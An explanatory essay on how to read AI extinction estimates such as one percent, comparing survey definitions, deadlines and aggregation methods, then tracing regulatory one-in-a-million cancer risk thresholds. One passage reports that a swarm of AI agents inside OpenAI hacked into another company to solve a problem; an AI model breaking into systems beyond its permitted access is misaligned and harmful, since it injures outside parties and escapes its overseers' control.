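# Whether a one-percent chance of human extinction counts as reassuring

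## What does a one-percent estimate of extinction claim?

Some forecasters put the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction at around one percent. That is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million risk at which regulators often start to act, for example on the risk of cancer from lifetime exposure to a chemical. Yet people often call one percent low, and some find it reassuring.

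The cancer figure is an *individual risk*, the chance of harm to one person. The extinction figure is a *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. *Expected deaths* are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so if a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, the total is one expected death.

An *extinction estimate* is a stated probability that humanity dies out by a given date, from a given cause or from any cause. To interpret "one percent", a reader needs to know the event, the cause and the deadline, and it helps to know who gave the estimate. In conversation, people leave most of this out. They quote figures for "p(doom)", an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but the event and the deadline vary by speaker. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks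 containment* lists several such figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but we can't tell from it whether he is more worried about extinction, because things could go really badly and still leave most people alive.

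### The event

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain and distant events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It brought experts on several dangers together with superforecasters, people with an accurate record on short-range forecasts, and offered them money for persuading one another. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked about extinction and about "catastrophe", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

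In these forecasts, extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A world with 4,000 survivors counts as extinct, and a world with 100,000 people scattered over remote islands does not, however bleak their prospects. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That is a reason to doubt extinction, but it does almost nothing to rule out a catastrophe. The median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI-caused catastrophe at 2.13%. Among AI experts the medians were 3% and 12%. In both groups, the median for catastrophe was four to six times the median for extinction.

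AI researchers have mostly answered a broader question. The research group AI Impacts has polled them four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses control of its future for good. If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI takes control permanently, that everyone dies in a quarter of those cases, and that AI could not kill everyone in any other way, she can consistently answer 10% to AI Impacts and 2.5% to the XPT.

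Some survey respondents distinguish extinction from disempowerment. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One commented that they would put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another found disempowerment hard to define, since it's unclear how much control most people have over their lives today.

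A third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which asked about a worldwide AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This would include an engineered plague that killed a sixth of humanity, even if the survivors rebuilt everything, but not a permanent loss of control in which nobody is killed. The LEAP and AI Impacts events therefore overlap, but each includes outcomes the other excludes, so there is no fixed rate for converting estimates of one into estimates of the other.

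"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts over three rounds, and gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% probability of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports this as a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, one paragraph after Hinton's 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. NDTV states the thresholds, but a reader who skims will see two matching figures, even though killing everyone would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths as the one-million threshold.

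Estimates from the same LEAP panel differ widely depending on how severe an event must be to count. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% or 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

### The cause and the deadline

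The best-known one-percent figure comes from the 2022 tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median domain expert put it at 6%. Both estimates cover extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pathogens. For AI alone, the superforecasters' median was the 0.38% given above, so citing the tournament for "superforecasters say there's a one-percent chance that AI kills us all" overstates their estimate by a factor of more than two and a half. The AI experts' 3% better supports a claim about what AI experts think, but it comes from only about thirty people.

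Attributing a disaster to AI takes some judgement too. If someone uses an AI model to design a virus, the deaths could be counted under AI or under pandemics. The LEAP forecasters who gave AI a large share of all catastrophic risk tended to argue that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial on their own. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

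The estimates depend more on the deadline than on anything else. The tournament superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The 2030 figure is one in a million, which is the regulator's threshold, and the 2100 figure is 3,800 times as large.

A one-percent chance by 2100 and a ten-percent chance within a decade are much further apart than they look. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, while 1% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 0.014% a year, a ratio of close to eighty. The even spread is a simplification, and a forecaster who expects the danger to pass once people have learned to control advanced AI would put nearly all of the risk in the early years. Still, the two percentages alone don't show that one person is ten times as worried as the other, because they cover different lengths of time.

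Some estimates have no deadline or depend on conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who thinks regulation is likely could accept Williams's figure and still have a much lower overall estimate.

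The LEAP figures are also conditional. The median expert gave the large catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. The median was 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. A reader who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would estimate about 6%.

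Deadlines also change when people repeat an estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but its summary attributes the estimate to a group, "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", and changes the period to "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about four. The shorter deadline clearly comes from Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation had prompted Hubinger's post. Coxon had written that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

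### The current figures

The table gives the most recent medians, along with two prominent individual estimates. The events differ from row to row, for the reasons above.

| When | Who answered | Event and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment; no deadline | 10% |
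| February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100; no cause specified | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel | AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| May–June 2026 | All three LEAP groups | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
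| September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% (one person) |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI causes human extinction within a decade | Over 10% (one person) |

Hinton told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was accepting a figure as reasonable, which is a weaker claim than having calculated one.

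The AI Impacts survey has by far the largest sample of specialists. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading venues in the field, using 19,874 email addresses, and got 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median was 10%, double the 5% of the 2023 survey, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

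The spread of estimates matters more here than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and about a quarter answered 25% or more. Portfolio similarly reports that, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

Smaller groups' answers depend heavily on who is in them. The 59 summit attendees mostly work on existential risk, and people who choose that career tend to already think the risk is large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard had a median estimate in the 40–60% band before the speakers began. Selection can also produce low estimates. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research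 Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed, and sorted them into a concerned group and a sceptical group. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, the question as AI Impacts worded it. The result matches the human median, but this is weak confirmation because the models learn from text written by people, and a good deal of that text presumably discusses the surveys.

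One percent is at the low end of the published expert medians, and it is not a consensus. It is the lower quartile of AI researchers' estimates, and superforecasters gave lower estimates for AI, at least in 2022, before ChatGPT. But the recent surveys of large groups cover disempowerment or mass death short of extinction, which should both get higher estimates than extinction itself. The AI experts' median for strict extinction, with fewer than 5,000 people left, was 3% by 2100, and it also dates from 2022. Someone who says one percent today and means literal extinction may therefore be closer to the middle of expert opinion than the table suggests, though people who give such small percentages may not mean them literally.

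## Does an answer of one percent mean one percent?

Someone who is nearly sure that AI won't kill everyone will probably say 0% or 1% if a pollster asks her for a percentage. If she says 1%, her actual estimate may be closer to one in a million. Anyone who reads her answer can't tell her apart from a forecaster who worked through the scenarios and arrived at one in a hundred.

### When the scale offers smaller numbers

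The XPT's organisers ran into this problem when they put the tournament's questions to the public. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. The organisers then surveyed the same people again with two changes. They showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). They also asked for answers in the form "1 in X" instead of percentages.

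Karger told 80,000 Hours that the median estimate for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The new answers are also hard to take literally. They make AI-caused extinction by 2100 a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, which would be a strange settled opinion for people who had recently said 2%. The examples also seem to have lowered the answers. When the organisers ran the survey again without the smallest probabilities on the list, several people picked the lowest one left. Karger doesn't know whether those people are bad at judging small probabilities or were just trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were just trying to say that, they would pick the lowest number on the form, whether it was 1% or 1 in 10 million, and that number wouldn't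 be an estimate of the risk.

Examples can also help. During the interview the host guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of about 1 in 50,000. But this was one person and one question, and Karger says nobody knows yet whether examples improve such forecasts on average. A guess about stings can also be checked against records, unlike one about human extinction.

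As of September 2024 the organisers had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. It would probably lower their answers by a factor smaller than 600,000, since superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many specialists have a figure in mind before anyone asks. But a factor of only 100 would still cut the AI experts' median from 3% to 0.03%. The tournament's participants also received background material listing seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have nudged people towards answers of a few percent.

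Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that the problem is very serious. She argues that a respondent whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels she must enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see why she would choose 5%. But the public's median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% before it collapsed, which weakens this argument. Her better argument uses the survey's data. If high percentages were mistakes that people correct on reflection, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI should give lower numbers than the rest, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

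Grace concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers would be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. The problem affects 1% answers most, because a researcher who gives one may have chosen the smallest number above zero, while a researcher who says 10% has passed over several smaller numbers.

### Why the mean can be several times the median

The lowest answers hardly affect the average, whatever respondents meant by them, while the highest answers affect it far more. If the quarter of AI Impacts respondents who answered 1% or less all meant zero, the survey's mean of 18.3% would fall by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

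The tournament's forecasters disagreed widely about the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. If we pool the estimates from all the experts and superforecasters, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the median is almost exactly 1%, the 5th percentile is about one in a million, and the 95th is 37%. Among the 88 superforecasters alone, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Reporting only the median would be accurate but would hide this disagreement.

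This made-up panel of five forecasters has roughly the same spread. The last column multiplies each probability by a world population of eight billion.

| Forecaster | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 8,000 |
| B | 0.1% | 8 million |
| C | 1% | 80 million |
| D | 5% | 400 million |
| E | 37% | 2.96 billion |
| Median | 1% | 80 million |
| Mean | 8.6% | 690 million |

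Suppose we have no idea which of the five is right and give each a one-in-five chance. The chance of extinction is then the sum of a fifth of each figure, which is the mean, 8.6%. An expected-loss calculation should use this number because the mean includes the possibility that E is right, weighted by its probability. The median doesn't reflect how high E's figure is. If E had said 2% instead of 37%, the median would still be 1%, but the mean would be 1.6%.

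The real data are similar. If we convert each tournament forecast into a constant annual risk, the mean is about nine times the median.

A fair objection to the mean is that it gives a lot of influence to whoever is most extreme. In a panel of a hundred, one careless person who answers 100% can raise the mean by nearly a percentage point. The median resists this. On the tournament questions that have since resolved, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes the corresponding root. It gives about 0.4% for the pooled tournament forecasts, because an estimate as low as one in a trillion pulls it down sharply.

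But distrust of extreme forecasters is a reason to give them less weight, while the median ignores how large their estimates are. Suppose we think E has only a 2% chance of being right, and split the other 98% evenly among A, B, C and D. The combined estimate is then about 2.2%, more than twice the median. To get back to 1%, we would have to dismiss E completely and doubt D as well.

### What the estimates rest on

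A forecaster may mean exactly 1% and still have no good basis for it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasts it with rain forecasts, which draw on physics and centuries of weather records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a hundred years of safety data. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no agreed method of calculation. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, because the forecasters have no knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In Shendruk's view, combining many such numbers only produces a single number with no basis.

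Forecasters normally earn trust through a track record, which takes a very long time to build for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events. If she is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is only 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none happens. Seeing none happen would therefore be fairly weak evidence about whether her 1% was ten times too high. Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to check, because extinction is a single event. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with an estimate of 0.01% and with one of 10%.

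The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Trusting the people who do best on short-range questions therefore gives us no obvious way to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who were among the organisers, had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing estimates of existential risk that anyone can act on, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

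*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion in the tournament, neither side had materially changed the other's views. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer. Karger told 80,000 Hours that their best question would narrow an initial gap of around 25 percentage points by about one. Both groups think they'll still disagree in 2030, whatever happens in the meantime.

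The AI Impacts survey has also drawn criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. Some of them told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the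 main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that it attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. Several critics pointed out that part of the survey's funding came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival.

Grace has a good answer to the concern that fearful researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation to the 2023 survey gave its topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the researchers who received it took part, compared with 4% in a similar recent survey, and around 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. If people with strong fears about AI had driven the result, leaving them out should lower it. But AI Impacts found that among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines, the median estimate for extinction or similar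 disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

Dietterich's point about assumptions is right for some questions but not for the ones that made headlines, since none of the three versions of the extinction question asks people to assume anything about what machines will be able to do. His complaint that respondents did no risk analysis is much harder to answer, and Grace hardly tries. She agrees that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable, but she defends the survey on other grounds. One is that it shows some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, even if every number in it is a guess. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would be a strong reason to relax if true. She also argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already relies on some guess about the harms,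 and that an open guess by thousands of informed people is often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision.

The general reply to Shendruk, Narayanan and Kapoor is that ignorance doesn't make a risk small. If an engineer says he can't estimate whether a dam will hold, people downstream don't conclude that it's safe. If the critics' argument is sound, it undermines an estimate of 0.0001% as much as one of 10%. Someone can consistently hold that we can't put a number on the risk, but she can't then conclude that it's negligible.

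I think the critics are right that anyone can invent a catastrophe, a point their opponents tend to skip. If a stranger announces that his new kettle will end the world, we needn't grant him a 1% chance merely because we haven't studied the kettle. A guess with nothing behind it should barely change what we already thought, and most of us would have thought it extremely unlikely that a kettle could end the world. But AI differs from the kettle in at least two ways. Many of the people who build it say they are worried, and there is now some evidence that AI systems can do harm that nobody told them to do. The Los Angeles Times describes how, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Breaking into a company is very far from killing eight billion people, and the incident doesn't settle whether the right figure is 0.1% or 10%,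 but it does make one in a million harder to justify as a starting estimate.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Someone who arrives at a very small probability usually has an argument for it, and the argument might contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety calculations for particle colliders as their main case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

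P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall chance is that figure times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed times the chance that it's flawed.

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Reviewers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The possibility of error then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the chance of disaster. That is a thousand times the reported figure, so the total is about one in a million, and it would stay there even if a refined calculation gave one in a trillion. Only a better check on the reasoning, or a better estimate of the chance of disaster if the reasoning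 is wrong, would change the total.

The same calculation applies to forecasters who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at one in a million. Suppose a forecaster relies on the argument about people in remote places. If she is 95% sure that it is sound, and thinks the risk would be 10% if it weren't, her overall estimate should be 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.5%. She may reasonably choose a much lower figure than 10%, and the result depends heavily on that choice, so the formula doesn't imply that everything is a serious threat. But to keep her estimate at one in a million, she has to be extremely confident either that her argument is sound or that the risk would be tiny even if it weren't.

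Poor evidence for the one-percent figure counts against both the people who cite it as a warning and those who cite it as reassurance. A campaigner who says that scientists have found a one-percent chance of extinction is claiming a measurement that nobody has made, and some of the answers behind the figure may have meant "almost never". An official who says that the chance is only one percent is relying on the same missing measurement. His argument depends on it more, because it requires that the risk is no higher than 1%, while the case for precaution requires only that the risk isn't tiny.

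Uncertainty also does more to raise a 1% estimate than to lower it, because the estimate can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by up to 99. If someone is 90% sure that 1% is right, putting the remaining 10% on "practically zero" lowers her overall estimate to 0.9%, while putting it on 20% raises her estimate to 2.9%.

Even if she is 90% sure that the 1% is an accident of the percentage scale and that the true figure is the public's 1 in 30 million, her overall estimate is still about 0.1%, a thousand times the one-in-a-million level. To get down to that level, she would have to be about 99.99% sure, and none of the evidence on how people answer these questions comes close to justifying that much confidence.

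## How small must a risk be before regulators ignore it?

A *de minimis* risk is one that a regulator judges too small to act on. The term comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." For cancer, the best-known cut-off is an *excess lifetime risk* of one in a million, which means that an exposure adds one in a million to a person's chance of developing cancer over a lifetime. About one person in three develops cancer anyway, so this increase is very small by comparison.

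### Where one in a million came from

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary advised Americans not to buy cranberries, because some of the crop contained traces of a weedkiller that causes cancer. The scare nearly ruined the cranberry industry. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that the secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help establish which cancer-causing substances were safe, and at what doses.

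In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, replied that no experiment can show that a dose is perfectly safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because a 4.5% risk would produce no tumours in 100 mice about one time in a hundred. With 1,000 tumour-free mice, the true risk could still be as high as 0.46%. It would take about 460 million tumour-free mice to show directly, with 99% confidence, that a risk was below one in 100 million.

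Mantel and Bryan proposed choosing a very small risk, calling it "virtual safety", and calculating the matching dose from tests at much higher doses. As an illustration they used a risk of one in 100 million, which they described as arbitrary, and they said other levels might suit other circumstances. Kelly reports that when Mantel was asked how he had picked the number, he answered, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

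To get from a tested dose to a virtually safe one, they had to assume how quickly risk falls with dose. They assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation down a bell curve, which they thought was slower than the real decline and therefore cautious. A risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The gap is 3.917, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300. If 100 mice had no tumours at some dose, the virtually safe dose was about 1/8,300 of it.

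The number mattered because the Delaney clause, which Congress passed in 1958, seemed to allow no risk at all. It bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress later applied the same rule to colour additives and livestock drugs, but made an exception for drugs that leave "no residue" in the meat, which covered diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that farmers gave cattle to make them grow faster. As laboratories got better at detecting traces, "no residue" became harder to achieve, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looked for a definition that didn't depend on the sensitivity of the test.

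In 1973 the FDA proposed to treat a residue as absent if it added a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in 100 million. In 1977 it changed the figure to one in a million. *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk* quotes the FDA scientist Joseph Rodricks, who recalls that the agency's general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, proposed the new figure.

When the FDA raised its risk threshold from one in 100 million to one in a million, it also changed how it calculated risk. It dropped the bell curve and assumed that risk falls in proportion to the dose, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. For the 100 mice without tumours, getting from 4.5% to one in a million this way means dividing the dose by 45,000. Mantel and Bryan's method divided it by 8,300 to reach one in 100 million. In this case the new rule would allow less than a fifth of the dose that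 the old one did, despite its higher threshold.

The FDA described a risk of one in a million as "essentially zero" and said that nobody should read it as an acceptable level of residues in meat. It asked for public comment on the level and received two comments.

Federal courts limited how far the FDA could extend the idea. In 1979 an appeals court ruled that the agency could generally ignore de minimis risks unless Congress had said otherwise. The FDA then applied the one-in-a-million standard to colour additives, but in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the court held that the Delaney clause allowed no exception for de minimis risks. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992) another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues that become concentrated in processed food, although the National Academy of Sciences' research council had supported the government's approach.

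Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996, but the clause still covers food and colour additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency said doesn't occur in humans.

### How a cancer threshold works

Regulators usually start with data on animals fed large amounts of a substance, or on people with unusual exposure to it, often at work. The doses have to be large because a risk of one in a million would not show up in any affordable number of mice. *Carcinogenic risk of food additive AF-2 banned in Japan* reports a test in which 12.1% of mice developed stomach tumours when AF-2, a preservative, made up 0.05% of their food, and 58.8% did when it made up 0.45%.

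Toxicologists use data like these to calculate a *slope factor*, the added lifetime cancer risk for each milligram of the substance that a person takes in daily per kilogram of body weight. They normally use an upper bound on the slope, roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, and assume that even the smallest dose carries some risk. They then multiply the slope factor by a person's estimated average daily dose over a lifetime and compare the result with the threshold.

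*Phenolic compounds occurrence and human health risk assessment*, a study of water in South Africa's Western Cape, estimated a daily dose of 0.0000235 milligrams of 4-chlorophenol per kilogram of body weight for one brand of bottled water. Multiplying that dose by the study's slope factor of 0.011 gives an excess lifetime risk of about 0.00000026, or roughly one in four million. A regulator that ignores risks below one in a million would take no action.

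The researchers assumed that people would drink the water for ten years of a 70-year life, and the usual method averages the dose over the whole life. Someone who drank it for all 70 years would get seven times the average dose, raising the risk to about 1.8 in a million, which is above the threshold. Whether the water passes therefore depends on how long the assessor assumes people will drink it.

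The estimate is also deliberately high. Assessors use the upper end of the range for the slope, and for individual risk they often assume a person has the greatest plausible exposure for a lifetime. For the sweetener saccharin, the FDA estimated 1,200 cancer deaths a year and explained that the true number lay between zero and 1,200. In this setting, a risk estimate of one in a million is an upper bound that the true risk should not exceed.

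Going over the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a ban. *Health Misinformation about Toxic-Site Harm* explains that at California's contaminated sites, a reading above the one-in-a-million screening level calls for at least some further testing. The state uses a looser level, one in 100,000, to decide which exposures carry "no significant risk".

### How far the line moves

American workplaces got a different threshold after a dispute over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1977 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set out to cut workers' exposure to carcinogens as far as technology and cost allowed. The Supreme Court struck down its benzene standard in 1980 because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. As *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* notes, the ruling gave agencies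 a strong reason to calculate risks before regulating them.

Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

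Read literally, his examples also differ in their units, since one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who has four drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 100,000 drinks, and at one in a billion each, her total risk would be about one in 10,000. That is a tenth of the benzene figure, but it's not obviously trivial.

OSHA settled on one in a thousand as its usual benchmark for a significant risk. *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) reports that labour groups worried the agency and some industry lawyers had started to treat any smaller risk as insignificant. The Supreme Court had said only that a risk of one in a thousand could be significant, which left open whether a risk of one in 2,000 could be too.

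The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million at Superfund sites, the abandoned waste sites it cleans up. One in a million is the starting point for choosing a cleanup target, but site managers can settle on a higher risk when cost or technology justifies it. Under a 1991 directive, they need adequate justification to clean up a site already within the range. For hazardous air pollution, the EPA tries to keep the most exposed person's risk below one in 10,000 regardless of cost, and the risk for as many people as possible below one in a million where this is feasible and affordable.

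The EPA has used different thresholds in its other programmes. It classed waste as hazardous if the risk from leaching was above one in 100,000, but took waste off the hazardous list only if the risk was below one in a million. For carcinogens in drinking water, it normally set a goal of zero but based the enforceable limit on what treatment plants could achieve. Kelly found that the target risks in EPA rules for arsenic alone varied by a factor of a million.

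Agencies' decisions follow a somewhat clearer pattern than the numbers they write down. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions on carcinogens to see which risks agencies had chosen to reduce. For public exposures, agencies acted on every chemical that gave the most exposed person a risk above four in a thousand. They never acted on a risk below one in 10,000 for small populations, or below one in a million when a substance reached the whole US population.

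This makes sense if we count expected deaths as well as individual risk. If 1,000 people live near a plant that gives each of them a one-in-10,000 risk of cancer, the expected number of cancers is 0.1. If 230 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number is 230, even though each person's risk is a hundred times lower. The EPA used this reasoning when it declined to limit radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. It conceded that the risk to the nearest residents might have justified a rule on its own, but the total expected deaths were very low.

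Between the two lines, agencies mostly decided by cost, regulating a substance if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved and otherwise leaving it alone. Travis and colleagues based this finding on only 23 chemicals, and nearly all the decisions in their combined chart came from the Reagan years, so it may describe one administration's habits. They found no strong correlation between population size alone and regulation. The pattern appears only when they plot individual risk against expected deaths.

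Travis and colleagues examined which risks agencies chose to reduce, and were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. Eight years later, Sadowitz and Graham compared the thresholds in statutes and rules, which often rest on different assumptions about exposure. They found no coherent approach, and noted that levels from one in 100 to one in 100 million had regulatory importance somewhere. They also doubted that one number could work everywhere, because officials have to consider how many people are at risk, how good the evidence is and what it would cost to reduce the risk.

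### Nuclear power and the difference between a year and a lifetime

Britain uses two thresholds for risks to the public from industrial sites, and its nuclear regulator applies the same two to accidents at nuclear sites. A risk of death above one in 10,000 a year to someone living nearby is "unacceptable" except in unusual circumstances. A risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". A risk between the two is a *tolerable risk*, which people accept for the sake of the benefits as long as the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

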